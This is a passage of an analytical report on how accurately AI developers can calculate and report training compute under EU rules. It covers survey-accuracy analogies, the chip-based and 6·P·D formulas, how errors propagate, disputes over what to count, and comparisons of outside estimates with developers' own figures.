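The tax report covers three months at once, and this seems to affect the answers. In the tax data, a workplace's headcount changed by an average of 9.8 per cent between the last month of one quarter and the first month of the next, but by only 7.0 per cent between months in the same quarter. In the monthly survey, the averages were 7.5 and 7.2 per cent. People filling in three months together apparently smooth out some of the changes. A developer that documents a long training run in one sitting might also smooth out changes during the run.

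To find out how businesses arrived at their figures, BLS phoned a sample of 3,002 workplaces in 2008, and 63 per cent answered at least some of the questions. BLS had picked nearly all of them because their two figures disagreed, so the results describe businesses with a known problem. Many also couldn't explain the tax figure, often because an outside accountant or payroll company had prepared it. Among those that could answer about both reports, the interviewers found:

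| | Tax report | Monthly survey |
|---|---|---|
| Counted employees over the wrong period | 48% | 15% |
| Wrongly included or excluded a type of employee | 42% | 46% |
| Counted pay cheques instead of people | 10% | 12% |

Only 8 per cent of the workplaces used a different source for each report, such as payroll for one and memory for the other, so memory explains little of the disagreement. Different people prepared the two reports at 59 per cent of the workplaces. The most common mistake about the reporting period was to count everyone who had worked at any time in the month. A clerk can make this mistake even when reading the payroll correctly.

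How much the mistake matters depends on how fast employment is changing. Groen describes the gap as the change in employment multiplied by the difference in how the business counts, so there is no gap if either is zero. Using the wrong period can matter a lot in December, when employers take on extra staff for the holidays, but hardly matters when employment is steady. Similarly, the choice of rule for counting training compute hardly matters if a developer does almost nothing after the main training run.

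The tax report is compulsory, yet businesses were more likely to use the wrong period for it than for the survey, possibly because the tax depends on wages, not headcount, so a business has little to lose if the headcount is slightly wrong. BLS interviewers also discuss the definition with some survey respondents, while nobody does this for the millions who file the tax report. A regulator that legally requires a developer to answer may therefore still get an answer based on the wrong definition.

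Using different periods for the two reports made a workplace 9 percentage points more likely to have figures that disagreed. Having different people prepare them added 3 points. Using different data sources added about 4.5 points, but this wasn't statistically significant. The figures disagreed at 96 per cent of the workplaces, so the interviews could hardly have shown large effects.

In the larger matched sample, the gap between the two headcounts was about 4.5 employees smaller at workplaces whose companies sent BLS an electronic file than at workplaces that answered by phone, after allowing for size and industry. Companies that send files may simply be better organised, and they usually send both reports to the same collection centre. In retail, researchers can sometimes avoid asking anyone. Olson, Lin and Banks (2017), in *Evaluating data quality in reports of sales in a retail establishment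 survey*, note that researchers in developed countries can easily get product sales from electronic records such as till data.

### Marking the estimates

The Census Bureau surveys businesses every five years in its Economic Census. Answering is compulsory, but some businesses don't reply and others send figures that are clearly wrong, so the Bureau fills in or corrects the data. For the 2012 census, it didn't record where an analyst's correction came from. In 2017 it began recording whether each one came from the business itself, administrative records such as tax files, another survey, another reliable source such as an annual report, or an analyst's estimate.

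Ward and Willimack, in *A Preliminary Evaluation of New Response Metric Calculations*, used these marks to work out how much of the total came from dependable sources:

response rate = (value reported by businesses + value from good outside sources) ÷ total value × 100

Suppose three businesses have revenues of $80 million, $15 million and $5 million. The first reports its own figure, the Bureau takes the second from tax records, and an analyst estimates the third. The response rate is 95 per cent and the imputation rate is 5 per cent.

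If the Bureau had accepted analysts' estimates as good data, the 2017 response rate for revenue would have been 5.6 percentage points higher. The difference was 0.7 points for utilities, 10.2 for wholesale trade and 14.7 for transport and warehousing. Without the marks, readers could not tell that the transport figures relied so much more on estimates.

The marks also made it easier to compare one census with the next. Ward and Willimack calculate that the response rate fell by 6.7 points between 2012 and 2017, though they had to assume that analysts used estimates as often in 2012 as in 2017. The 2017 census had a smaller budget, started late, took place entirely online, and overlapped with a government shutdown in its final weeks, any of which might explain the fall.

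These rates show how much of the data the Bureau estimated, but not how wrong the estimates were. They also count everything a business sends in as reported, even if its accountant divided the revenue in proportion to payroll without saying so. A compute form could deal with this by having the developer mark each input, such as chip-hours, utilisation and synthetic data, as logged, calculated or remembered.

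### What managers know about their own companies

Most of the accountants and payroll clerks had records to consult. Researchers have also tested how accurate managers' beliefs about their companies are when the managers don't look anything up. Mezias and Starbuck (2003) point out in *Studying the Accuracy of Managers' Perceptions* that few studies had done this, and that those few often found managers very inaccurate.

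The two researchers ran their own tests, which Starbuck summarised in a slide titled *My own efforts to study the accuracy of perceptions*. One group was executive MBA students, who are typically working managers. About 35 per cent of them were within 11 per cent of the correct figure. Another 35 per cent were too low by at least three-quarters, and 24 per cent were too high by 200 to 4,800 per cent. A manager at the top of that range would put a $10 million item at $490 million. At a very large company, 40 to 80 per cent of those asked said they didn't know, presumably depending on the question.

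*Methodological Challenges Posed by Measures of Performance* (Starbuck, 2004) also reports that neither experience nor specialising in the subject made managers more accurate. This is surprising, and if the same is true of engineers, asking the most senior one would not produce a more accurate compute figure.

But the errors may not all be the managers' fault. Starbuck and Mezias (1996), in *Opening Pandora's box*, had themselves warned that such errors might come from the research methods. An error of 4,800 per cent could mean a manager had misread the units or was thinking of a different part of the company. The figures that researchers treat as correct can also be wrong. Starbuck cites a 1977 study by San Miguel that found a 30 per cent error rate in the research spending recorded in Compustat, a large database of company accounts. Some of those errors came from the companies' reports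 and some from Compustat's processing.

In *The Past Is the Past or Is It*, Golden (1992) asked chief executives to describe their company's current strategy, then asked them two years later what the strategy had been at the time of the first interview. In 58 per cent of cases, the second account did not match the first, which he had validated. Golden thought the executives might have forgotten, or might have been trying to make their past decisions look better.

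Miller, Cardinal and Glick (1997) re-examined Golden's study in *Retrospective reports in organizational research* and concluded that "the situation is not so dire". They think researchers can use retrospective reports if the measure is reliable. This condition is reasonable, because if an executive would label the same strategy differently a week later, a different label after two years doesn't show that he has forgotten anything. Golden (1997) replied in *Further remarks on retrospective accounts in organizational and strategic management research* that they had left out important aspects of his work and compared it with studies that weren't comparable.

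Some evidence suggests that executives can label a current strategy fairly consistently. *Perceptual and Archival Measures of Miles and Snow's Strategic Types* (1990) compared self-descriptions with archival data from more than 400 hospital organisations, and the results generally matched the predictions. If Golden's labels were about as reliable, labelling errors probably don't explain all of his 58 per cent.

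Training compute is more definite than a strategy, and an engineer who planned a run around a compute budget might remember the figure for years. An executive's account of past safety testing is closer to what Golden studied, since the executive has to summarise many decisions and has an obvious temptation to make them look better. The household record checks found little sign of memory fading over four months, but Golden's gap was two years. After that long, an executive who says "I don't know" may be more useful than one who gives a confident summary, because the regulator can then ask for someone who has the test records.

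## Calculating training compute from logs and from assumptions

When nobody remembers a model's training compute, the developer can calculate it from the chips used and how long they ran, or from the size of the model and how much text it was trained on. The European Commission's July 2025 guidelines describe both methods and let developers use any other that is accurate enough. How accurate the result is depends mostly on which inputs the developer can read from a log and which it has to assume.

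### Starting from the chips

The first method multiplies four numbers:

C = N · L · H · U

Training compute in FLOP is C = N × L × H × U. N is the number of chips, L is the time they ran in seconds, H is the peak speed of one chip in FLOP per second, and U is the utilisation, the average share of that peak speed the chips achieved. N × L × H is the number of operations the chips could have done at full speed, and multiplying by U gives the number they actually did. If the number of chips changes during training, the developer applies the formula to each period separately and adds the results.

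N and L come from the job scheduler's log. Interruptions affect them less than one might expect. During the training of Meta's Llama 3, a chip failed about every three hours, but Erben and colleagues cite an estimate that these failures lowered utilisation by about 1 per cent.

H comes from the manufacturer's data sheet, which lists several speeds for the same chip. Halving the number of bits used to store each number typically doubles the speed. Nvidia's H100 can do about 10^15 operations per second on 16-bit numbers and about twice as many on 8-bit numbers. An engineer who uses the 8-bit speed for a 16-bit training run will calculate about twice the correct total. The Commission counts every operation equally, whatever the number format, so the format matters only for finding the right H.

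A large developer will have the format in its training settings, but smaller teams may never have chosen one. Epoch AI's *Estimating training compute of deep learning models* reports that a couple of PhD students answered roughly "I press the train button and wait" when asked how they had optimised their training.

U is the hardest input to get right. The Commission assumed 50 per cent in its worked examples, while Epoch AI suggested 30 per cent for large language models in 2022. For the same chip-hours, the Commission's figure gives a total two-thirds higher than Epoch AI's. Epoch AI also collected published rates, including 25 per cent for OpenAI's GPT-3 and 56.5 per cent for Google's LaMDA. Those models are old, but the typical range given by Erben and colleagues is still wide, at 20 to 60 per cent.

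A total calculated entirely from logged figures can still be wrong if the log records the wrong measure of utilisation. Many monitoring tools report the share of time in which a chip was doing anything. A chip can be busy 95 per cent of the time but achieve only 40 per cent of its peak speed, because it spends much of that time waiting for data from memory. If the engineer copies 95 per cent into the formula, her total will be more than twice the true one.

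The Frontier Model Forum, an association of large AI developers, describes a version of this method without U in its *Issue Brief* on measuring training compute. This version multiplies the chip-days by the chip's peak speed, so at 40 per cent utilisation the result is 2.5 times too high. It can still be useful as a quick test, because a model below a threshold on this calculation is certainly below it in reality.

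### Starting from the model

The second method needs only two numbers:

C ≈ 6 · P · D

P is the number of parameters, the adjustable numbers that make up the model. D is the number of tokens the model reads during training, including repeats. The 6 comes from counting the operations for one token:

1. The model reads the token and makes a prediction, which is the forward pass. Each parameter multiplies one incoming number, and the result goes into a running sum. That is two operations per parameter, or 2P.
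2. The training software then works backwards through the model to find out how each parameter contributed to the error. In every layer, it calculates how the error depends on the layer's parameters and how it depends on the layer's inputs. Each calculation costs about as much as the forward pass, so the backward pass costs 4P.
3. Together they cost 6P per token, and the model reads D tokens.

Updating the parameters also takes some computation, but the software does this only once per large batch of tokens, so the formula can omit it.

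Anyone with the finished model can count P exactly. D comes from the software that feeds in the training data, and it includes repeated passes, so it can be much larger than the dataset. One model in the Commission's annex has 2.6 billion parameters and was trained on 164 passes through 61 billion tokens of text, or about 10 trillion tokens in all. Its training compute was about 1.5 × 10^23 FLOP, above the EU's lower threshold. Using the dataset's size as D would give about 10^21 FLOP, far below the threshold. An engineer recalling how much data was used could easily say 61 billion tokens.

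For mixture-of-experts models, which use only some of their parameters to process each token, P should include only the parameters active for a given token. For example, a model with 400 billion parameters, 40 billion of them active, that trains on 10 trillion tokens uses about 2.4 × 10^24 FLOP. Someone who counted all 400 billion parameters would get 2.4 × 10^25 and wrongly place the model above the EU's upper threshold. The Commission defines P as the total number of parameters. This is correct for the dense models its formula covers, because all their parameters are active, but it could mislead a developer who applied the definition to another kind of model.

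Long texts also need a correction. The model compares each token with others in the same text, a step known as attention, and the number of comparisons grows with the length of the text. The formula omits these comparisons, so the Commission limits its use to "large" models, defined as those with many more parameters than one twelfth of the tokens in the input. As written, this limit excludes almost no models. For an input of 131,000 tokens, a twelfth is about 11,000, while the smallest model in the annex has 600 million parameters. The drafters may have meant the model's width (the length of the list of numbers that represents each token) instead of its parameter count. Width is typically in the thousands. More practically, Erben and colleagues recommend using a detailed formula if most of the training texts are longer than about 100,000 tokens.

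When a developer adapts an existing model and keeps some of its parameters fixed, each fixed parameter requires about four operations per token instead of six. If a model only generates text or scores another model's output, it runs only the forward pass, which requires two operations per parameter per token.

### Llama 3.1 405B by both methods

Meta's Llama 3.1 405B has 405 billion parameters. Erben and colleagues put its training compute at 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP using the simple formula, which implies that it read about 15.6 trillion tokens:

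6 × 4.05 × 10^11 × 1.56 × 10^13 ≈ 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP

Most of the training used texts of about 8,000 tokens, and about 5 per cent used texts of 131,000. Accounting for the text lengths and other details raised the total to 4.06 × 10^25. The simple formula's estimate was therefore about 6 per cent too low, a small error for a calculation with two inputs.

For the other method, Erben and colleagues give the number of chips as 16,384 H100s, and the Commission's annex gives the peak speed as 9.89 × 10^14 FLOP per second. Suppose, for illustration, that all the chips ran for 70 days (6.05 million seconds) at 40 per cent utilisation:

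16,384 × 6.05 × 10^6 × 9.89 × 10^14 × 0.40 ≈ 3.9 × 10^25 FLOP

The 70 days was chosen to fit, so the close match doesn't confirm the estimate. But the example shows how much the result depends on U. With the same chips and training time, 20 per cent utilisation gives 2.0 × 10^25 FLOP and 60 per cent gives 5.9 × 10^25. Llama is above the EU's upper threshold in every case, so the developer could have guessed U and still correctly concluded that the model exceeds it.

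Even with real logs, the two methods may be less independent than they look. Developers commonly measure utilisation by counting how many tokens per second the model processes and comparing this with the most the chips could manage. If r is the number of tokens per second, then:

U = (6 · P · r) ÷ (N · H)

Putting this into the first formula cancels N and H and leaves 6 · P · r · L. Since r · L is the number of tokens, D, the result is 6 · P · D again. If the two figures agree, the developer has done its arithmetic correctly, but any mistake in P or in the token count will affect both. An independent check needs a utilisation figure from another source, such as counters on the chips.

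The methods often disagree. Erben and colleagues compared them for 23 models whose developers had disclosed enough details, and found that the estimates differed by a factor of about 1.4, with a wide spread. They call the two sets of estimates comparable, which is fair for tracking trends in AI, but a 40 per cent difference is large when a model is near a threshold.

Erben and colleagues suggest that developers calculate training compute by both methods and report the harmonic mean, which is closer to the lower figure than an ordinary average. If one method gives 0.7 × 10^25 and the other 1.4 × 10^25, the harmonic mean is 0.93 × 10^25 and the ordinary average is 1.05 × 10^25, so the choice of average determines whether the model falls above or below 10^25. It would be better to find out why one figure is twice the other, and Erben and colleagues do recommend a more detailed calculation when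 the gap is large.

This kind of check would help with one of the Commission's own examples, an anonymous "Model H" in the annex with one billion parameters and 370,000 hours of training on H100 chips. The Commission assumed 50 per cent utilisation and arrived at 6.5 × 10^23 FLOP. To get the same total from 6 · P · D, the model would have to have been trained on about 108 trillion tokens, while no other model in the annex was trained on more than 36 trillion. If Model H was also trained on 36 trillion, the formula gives 2.2 × 10^23 FLOP, and utilisation was about 16 per cent. Perhaps the chips really did run that slowly, or perhaps the 370,000 hours included other work, such as running a larger model to guide the training. The chip-hours are a recorded figure, but we can't tell from them alone which explanation is right.

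### How errors combine

The first formula multiplies its inputs, so an error of 10 per cent in any one of them changes the total by 10 per cent. When several inputs are wrong, some of the errors will usually cancel. If the errors are small and independent of each other, the typical error in the total is:

e(C) ≈ √( e(N)² + e(L)² + e(H)² + e(U)² )

Here e(N) is the typical percentage error in the number of chips, and so on for the others. Suppose the peak speed is exactly right, and the chips and the time have typical errors of 2 and 5 per cent. The engineer has no record of utilisation, so she assumes 40 per cent, when it could reasonably be anything from 30 to 50. That is an error of about 25 per cent of her figure. These numbers are illustrative, and they give the first line of the table:

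| | Chips | Time | Utilisation | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Utilisation assumed | 2% | 5% | 25% | 26% |
| Chips and time exact, utilisation assumed | 0% | 0% | 25% | 25% |
| Utilisation logged | 2% | 5% | 3% | 6% |

Because the formula squares the errors, the largest one accounts for nearly all of the total error. Perfect records of the chips and the time would reduce the total by only about one percentage point, while a good record of utilisation would cut it by three-quarters. A developer could truthfully tell a regulator that its figure came "from the cluster logs", and the figure could still be off by a quarter because the logs didn't include utilisation.

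The errors aren't always independent. If they all raise the estimate, the first line is too high by a factor of 1.02 × 1.05 × 1.25, or 34 per cent. Errors also won't average out if a developer divides its training into five phases and assumes 40 per cent utilisation for each, because all five estimates rely on the same guess.

The 6 per cent shortfall for Llama is a different kind of error. The simple formula leaves out attention, so it always underestimates compute for models of this kind. An engineer should correct for this directly instead of adding it to the margin of error.

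When total compute is the sum of several pieces of work, a small piece with poor records can add as much error as a much larger one. The invented model from the earlier examples used 0.98 × 10^25 FLOP for the main training run and 0.12 × 10^25 for fine-tuning and synthetic data. A 6 per cent error in the main run is about 0.06 × 10^25. If the data team kept poor records, its figure could be wrong by 50 per cent, which is also 0.06 × 10^25. Better records from the data team would then improve the estimate as much as removing every remaining error in the main log.

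### The Commission's 30 per cent margin

The European Commission accepts any estimate that is, in the developer's "best judgement", accurate to within 30 per cent of the reported figure. It also expects the developer to document its method, assumptions and uncertainties. The Commission says it allows this margin because precise figures are difficult to get, for example when training is not yet complete.

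According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of Guidelines for GPAI Models*, a developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of reaching 10^25 FLOP or reasonably foreseeing that it will, and must include its compute estimate and method. Before training starts, there is no utilisation log, so the developer has to assume a utilisation figure, perhaps from a similar run. Once training has finished, it can replace the assumption with a record. The Commission allows the same 30 per cent margin in both cases, although the logs could support a much smaller one.

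If a developer reports R, the true figure may be anywhere from 0.7R to 1.3R. The model could therefore be on either side of the 10^25 threshold if R is between about 7.7 × 10^24 and 1.43 × 10^25. For example, a developer that reported 8 × 10^24 in good faith could have used 1.04 × 10^25. With a margin of 6 per cent, this uncertain range would shrink to between about 9.4 × 10^24 and 1.06 × 10^25.

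The compliance officer's figure of 9.8 × 10^24 in the earlier example is also within the margin, because the true figure was 12 per cent higher. The Commission designed the margin to allow for imprecise measurement, but it also lets misunderstandings like hers go unnoticed.

"Best judgement" refers to what the developer believes, and the Commission doesn't specify how sure the developer has to be. If her errors follow a bell curve, the engineer with a typical error of 26 per cent will be off by more than 30 per cent about one time in four. She could honestly say that her estimate is probably within the margin, but not that she is confident it is. If utilisation were logged and her typical error were 6 per cent, her estimate would almost always be within the margin.

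The duty to document assumptions makes this judgement easier to question. A regulator who reads "utilisation 40 per cent, assumed from an earlier run" on the form can ask for the log of that run, but one who reads only "9.8 × 10^24, estimated" doesn't know what to ask for. The European Commission's web page *Guidelines for providers of general-purpose AI models* says that the guidelines will guide enforcement. Enforcement has included the power to fine developers since 2 August 2026. That month, the Commission's website still offered the July 2025 version of the guidelines.

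More developers now have to calculate their training compute. In April, Bertuzzi (2026) wrote in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* that tens of models were likely to pass 10^25 FLOP within months. Models far above that threshold won't need a precise figure, but it is hard to predict how many will be close enough to the threshold to need one.

### Disagreements about what to include

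Even a precise calculation depends on which work the rule includes. The Frontier Model Forum favours a fairly narrow count. Casper, Bailey and Schreier (2025), in *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting*, want developers to count everything they spent on the project, with a few exceptions. The Commission is somewhere in between:

| | European Commission | Frontier Model Forum | Casper and colleagues |
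|---|---|---|---|
| Generating private synthetic data | Counts, including discarded samples | No rule given | Counts |
| Training a teacher model | Doesn't count | No rule given | Counts, unless it was free and openly available |
| Discarded versions of the model | Don't count if people only learned from them | Don't count | Count |
| Recomputation to save memory | Doesn't count | Doesn't count | Counts |
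| Safety tests | Don't count | No rule given | Exempt if they only reduce risks to society |

The Commission's column applies to the upper threshold of 10^25 FLOP. For models below that level, the Commission counts only the computation that directly updates the parameters, so a developer may need two correct totals for one model.

The compute for synthetic data is the easiest of these to calculate, because generating text takes only forward passes. Suppose the developer in the earlier example used a 350-billion-parameter model to write one trillion tokens of training text. That took 7 × 10^23 FLOP, at two operations per parameter per token. If the data team kept only the best tenth, counting just that text would give 7 × 10^22 FLOP. The Commission wants the larger figure, but the discarded text may no longer exist, and the team might not remember how much it discarded.

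A teacher model is one whose outputs a developer uses to train another, usually smaller, model. The Commission counts the computation used to generate private training data with the teacher, but not the computation used to train the teacher. Casper and colleagues think this kind of exclusion is a loophole. Their example is DeepSeek-V3, whose developer reported direct costs of less than $6 million although V3 had been trained on outputs from another of its models, DeepSeek-R1. They conclude that the real cost was much greater. That seems likely, but they couldn't say by how much because DeepSeek hadn't reported the cost of R1, and the example is about money rather than FLOP.

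The backward pass needs intermediate results from the forward pass. Storing them takes a lot of memory, so developers often delete them and recompute them when needed. Recomputing all of them raises the compute per token by a third, from 6P to 8P. The Forum leaves recomputation out because it doesn't make the model any more capable. Casper and colleagues want to count it because the chips performed the operations.

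This dispute also affects the choice of formula. The formula 6 · P · D leaves out recomputation, while a count of operations from the chips includes it. Under the Commission's rule, a developer with an excellent hardware log therefore has to subtract recomputation from the logged total, and may have to estimate the amount.

Whether to count the compute used to train discarded versions is harder to decide on principle. The Forum argues that the final model doesn't explicitly contain any information from them. Casper and colleagues reply that developers often train several versions and release the best, so the rejected versions are part of how they arrived at the released one. They worry mainly that a narrow rule gives developers a reason to move work into categories that don't count.

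Both sides have an interest in the outcome. The Forum's members are among the companies that would have to comply. Schreier works for the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for stricter regulation of AI and funds fellowships for Casper and Bailey. Casper and colleagues have the better argument about discarded versions when a developer chooses one of several candidates. Their argument is weaker for a failed experiment two years earlier that helped several later models. They accept that some cases will be unclear, and they propose requiring an itemised report that an auditor can check, with a reason for every estimate and exemption.

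They are most willing to make an exception for safety work. They would exempt fine-tuning that teaches a model to refuse criminal requests, so that developers aren't discouraged from doing it. Erben and colleagues warn against exempting safety training, because it often also makes models more capable. They calculate that one stage of fine-tuning for Tülu 405B, a model built on Llama 3.1 405B, took about 5 × 10^20 FLOP, roughly 80,000 times less than the original training. Including or exempting an amount that small hardly affects the total.

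The larger items can affect it a great deal. Suppose the developer in the earlier example had also trained its own teacher model, discarded some versions and used some recomputation. In units of 10^25 FLOP, with the Forum's figure leaving out synthetic data because its brief has no rule for it, the totals would be:

| | Computation used | European Commission | Frontier Model Forum | Casper and colleagues |
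|---|---|---|---|---|
| Main training run | 0.98 | 0.98 | 0.98 | 0.98 |
| Fine-tuning | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| Private synthetic data | 0.07 | 0.07 | – | 0.07 |
| Teacher model | 0.50 | – | – | 0.50 |
| Discarded versions | 0.20 | – | – | 0.20 |
| Recomputation | 0.10 | – | – | 0.10 |
| Total | 1.90 | 1.10 | 1.03 | 1.90 |

The five engineers who answered from memory gave answers that were too low by 0.2 on average and by 0.4 at worst. Switching from the Commission's rule to the one that Casper and colleagues propose adds 0.8, twice the largest of those errors. Without the teacher model, the switch would still add 0.3. All these numbers are invented, so they show only that a definition can matter more than a faulty memory, not how often it does.

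A broader rule would also make the total harder to calculate from records. The main run has a clear entry in the scheduler's log, but another team may have trained the teacher model a year earlier, and the discarded versions may have no label linking them to this model. Casper and colleagues allow reasonable estimates where precise figures aren't available, so their total would probably include more assumptions than the Commission's. With the itemised report they recommend, a regulator could see which items were based on assumptions and add up only the items its own law covers.

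## Outside estimates compared with developers' own figures

When a developer doesn't publish its training compute, outsiders can try the same calculations with fewer of the inputs. Sometimes the developer later releases its own figure, and comparing the two gives some idea of how much accuracy outsiders lose without access to the logs.

### How Epoch AI estimates compute

The research group Epoch AI keeps a database of more than 3,700 AI models. Epoch AI's *Estimation* explains how staff fill in the training compute. They copy the developer's figure if one has been published. Otherwise, they prefer to count operations from the model's size and training data, because calculating from the chips usually means guessing the utilisation. In a study of 63 leading models released since 2018, Epoch AI had utilisation estimates for only 22.

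When the developer has disclosed too little for either calculation, Epoch AI estimates compute from benchmark scores. Staff take models with known training compute, plot their scores on a benchmark against that compute, and fit an S-shaped curve. They then read off the compute at which the curve matches the new model's score. They repeat this for many benchmarks and combine the results with anything they know about the developer's chips.

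This method assumes that the new model gains about as much from each operation as the older ones did. That assumption fails for DeepSeek-V3. Epoch AI's *What went into training DeepSeek R1* puts the compute for Meta's Llama 3 70B at about twice that of V3, although V3 scored much better. Inferring V3's compute from Llama's scores would therefore have overestimated it by more than a factor of two.

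Epoch AI gives each entry one of three confidence labels. Each label stands for a band that staff think has a 90 per cent chance of containing the true value:

| Label | Width of the band | What puts a model there | Band around an estimate of 10^25 FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confident | A factor of 3 either way | The developer reported the figure, or staff had to assume only the utilisation | 3.3 × 10^24 to 3 × 10^25 |
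| Likely | A factor of 10 | Something more is unclear, such as the number format | 10^24 to 10^26 |
| Speculative | A factor of about 31 | Staff had to estimate the main inputs, such as the chips and the training time | 3.2 × 10^23 to 3.1 × 10^26 |

Epoch AI labels its training compute estimate for MedBERT, a medical language model, "Likely". The developers reported training it on one chip for a week but didn't report the number format, which could change the estimate by a factor of four. Epoch AI labels its estimate for OpenAI's GPT-4 "Speculative" because it had only secondhand reports of the model's training time and hardware.

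Even the narrowest band is far wider than the 30 per cent margin that the European Commission allows. A model with a "Speculative" estimate of 10^25 FLOP could be well below the EU's upper threshold or above California's. The label reflects the least certain of three entries (compute, parameters and dataset size), so the compute figure may be more certain than its label suggests.

The bands are Epoch AI's own judgement. To measure the error, someone would have to collect the cases where a developer later published its figure and count how many of those figures fell inside the band. Epoch AI has tested some parts of the process. The language model it uses to find the number format was wrong for 4 per cent of 192 models. In its earlier guide, Epoch AI compared its two main methods on a few models and found that they never differed by more than a factor of 1.7. But both methods rely on what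 the developer has disclosed, so both could be wrong even when they agree.

### An estimate 88 times too high

The largest documented mismatch concerns carbon emissions, but most of it came from a mistake about how much computation was done. In 2019, Google researchers published a language-model design called the Evolved Transformer, which they had found by neural architecture search, in which a program generates thousands of designs, trains each one briefly and keeps the best. Strubell, Ganesh and McCallum (2019), in *Energy and Policy Considerations for Deep Learning in NLP*, estimated that the search had emitted the equivalent of 626,155 pounds (284 tonnes) of carbon dioxide. Patterson, Gonzalez and colleagues (2021), a group that included everyone who had written the Evolved Transformer paper, put the figure at 3.2 tonnes in *Carbon Emissions and Large Neural Network Training*.

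Strubell and colleagues began with numbers from that paper. The search had taken 979 million training steps, and Google's TPU v2 chip needed 10 hours for 300,000 steps:

979,000,000 ÷ 300,000 × 10 ≈ 32,600 chip-hours

This almost exactly matched Google's own figure of 32,633 hours. But to turn hours into emissions, they needed to know how much power the chip used. They could find no public figure, so they worked out how long the search would have taken on Nvidia's P100 chips instead.

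For this conversion, they used the published training speed of a large model, which had needed eight P100s for 84 hours to complete 300,000 steps. Google had actually run the search on a smaller model to save time and money. It had also processed an eighth as much text in each step, so one P100 would have been enough. Patterson and colleagues corrected both points, then replaced the remaining assumptions with Google's own figures:

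| Correction | Divides the estimate by | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Original estimate | – | 284 tonnes |
| Smaller model | 2.3 | 122 tonnes |
| Less text per step, so one P100 instead of eight | 8 | 15.2 tonnes |
| Google's chips instead of P100s | 3.3 | 4.6 tonnes |
| Google's data centre, which uses less power for cooling and other overheads | 1.4 | 3.2 tonnes |
| Local electricity instead of the US average | About 1 | 3.2 tonnes |

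The first two corrections concern what Google ran, and they multiply to about 18.7. The other factor of 4.7 is harder to call a mistake, because Strubell and colleagues had chosen to estimate emissions for ordinary chips in an average data centre. Only the 18.7 would matter for training compute, since better cooling doesn't change the number of operations.

In their original results, Strubell and colleagues also calculated the cost of running the search in the cloud, and got $44,055 to $146,848 on TPUs and $942,973 to $3,201,722 on P100s. The P100 figures were about 21 times as high, which was a warning sign. Most of the gap came from assuming a larger job on the P100s, although TPUs are also more cost-efficient for suitable work, as Strubell and colleagues noted.

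Another error may have made the estimate look more accurate than it was. Strubell and colleagues assumed that each P100 used 189 watts, while Patterson and colleagues measured 296 watts on a similar task, counting everything in the rack. With the higher figure, the original estimate would have been about 445 tonnes.

Google's figure isn't purely a record either. Patterson and colleagues measured the chips' power use and had the data centre's monthly electricity figures. They say they had exact training times for Google's models, but their figure of 32,633 hours can also be calculated exactly from the published numbers, so they may have calculated it. Most of them were Google employees and so had an interest in a low figure. But anyone can check the largest correction, because the 2019 paper had described the smaller model, though Patterson and colleagues acknowledge that the details were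 scattered across several subsections.

Strubell and colleagues therefore had enough published information to get the computation right. They made their mistake in the P100 conversion, which they wouldn't have needed if Google had published the power figure.

Journalists then made another error by reporting the search's emissions as those of training a single model. Strubell and colleagues had estimated that one training run of the large model emitted 192 pounds, about 1/3,300 of the figure for the search.

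### Calculated and measured energy

Outside estimates can be much closer to developers' own figures when the estimator knows what was run. Patterson and colleagues compared their figures for several models with the results from two online calculators. ML Emissions gave between 0.53 and 1.64 times their figure, and Green Algorithms between 0.91 and 2.42 times. By geometric mean, ML Emissions was 8 per cent below their figures and Green Algorithms 48 per cent above.

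One cause of such errors is using a chip's rated power in place of a measurement. Google's TPU v3 has a rated maximum of 450 watts, but it used only 245 to 310 watts in training, including the fans, memory and other parts of the server. The rated figure would overstate the energy by 45 to 84 per cent. For the V100 chips that OpenAI used to train GPT-3, the rated figure would understate the energy, because the rating is 300 watts and OpenAI measured 330 for the whole system.

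Estimators can also misread a measurement. OpenAI told Patterson and colleagues that the V100 chips used for GPT-3 averaged 24.6 trillion operations per second, which is 20 per cent of their peak of 125 trillion. Epoch AI gives the utilisation as 25 per cent, citing a chart in Patterson and colleagues' paper. Calculating GPT-3's compute from its chip-hours at that higher rate would give a total about 27 per cent too high.

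Developers who have measurements can still make mistakes in the arithmetic. In *Primer* (2021), Google researchers reported the emissions from two large training runs, each of 71,800 chip-hours. They measured 343 watts per chip, allowed 8 per cent for data-centre overheads, and used 0.055 tonnes of carbon dioxide per megawatt-hour:

2 × 343 × 71,800 × 1.08 ÷ 1,000,000 × 0.055 ≈ 2.9 tonnes

They reported 29.26 tonnes. Either the total or one of the inputs is wrong by a factor of ten.

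### What DeepSeek's $5.6 million paid for

Readers made the opposite mistake with DeepSeek-V3, treating the cost of one training run as the cost of the whole project. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) lists 2.788 million chip-hours on Nvidia H800s: 2.664 million for pre-training, 119,000 for extending the model to handle longer texts, and 5,000 for later training. DeepSeek assumed a rental price of $2 per chip-hour, which gives $5.576 million.

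The GPU hours presumably come from DeepSeek's logs, but the rental price is an assumption. Patel, Kourabi and colleagues (2025) write in *DeepSeek Debates* that DeepSeek mostly runs its own data centres, so it may never have rented the GPUs. DeepSeek also stated that the cost figure covered only the official training of V3 and left out earlier research and experiments.

Epoch AI checked whether the hours DeepSeek reported for training V3 were plausible. V3 uses 37 billion parameters for each token and trained on 14.8 trillion tokens, so the usual formula gives about 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP. On Epoch AI's assumption about which version of the H800 DeepSeek had, the chips ran at about 23 per cent of their peak speed. That is low, so if anything DeepSeek used more hours than expected.

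*LLM Architecture, Scaling Laws, and Economics* (2025) does a similar check and estimates about 2.5 million hours, 10 per cent below the reported figure. Its cost estimate is only $2.9 million, mainly because it assumes a lower price per hour. These checks show that the hours fit the model's size and training data. They can't detect a false report in which the hours and tokens are consistent, because both numbers come from DeepSeek.

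Outsiders can't always compare their own estimates with a developer's figures. *Buy versus Build an LLM* (2026) lists published figures for several models. Apertus-70B, an open Swiss model, took about 6 million hours on H200 chips and trained on about 15 trillion tokens. If those chips have the same peak speed as the H100, these figures imply utilisation of about 29 per cent, which is plausible. For OpenAI's gpt-oss, the paper lists 2.1 million H100 hours but no token count. If training was 16-bit and utilisation was between 20 and 60 per cent, the compute could be anywhere from 1.5 × 10^24 to 4.5 × 10^24 FLOP.

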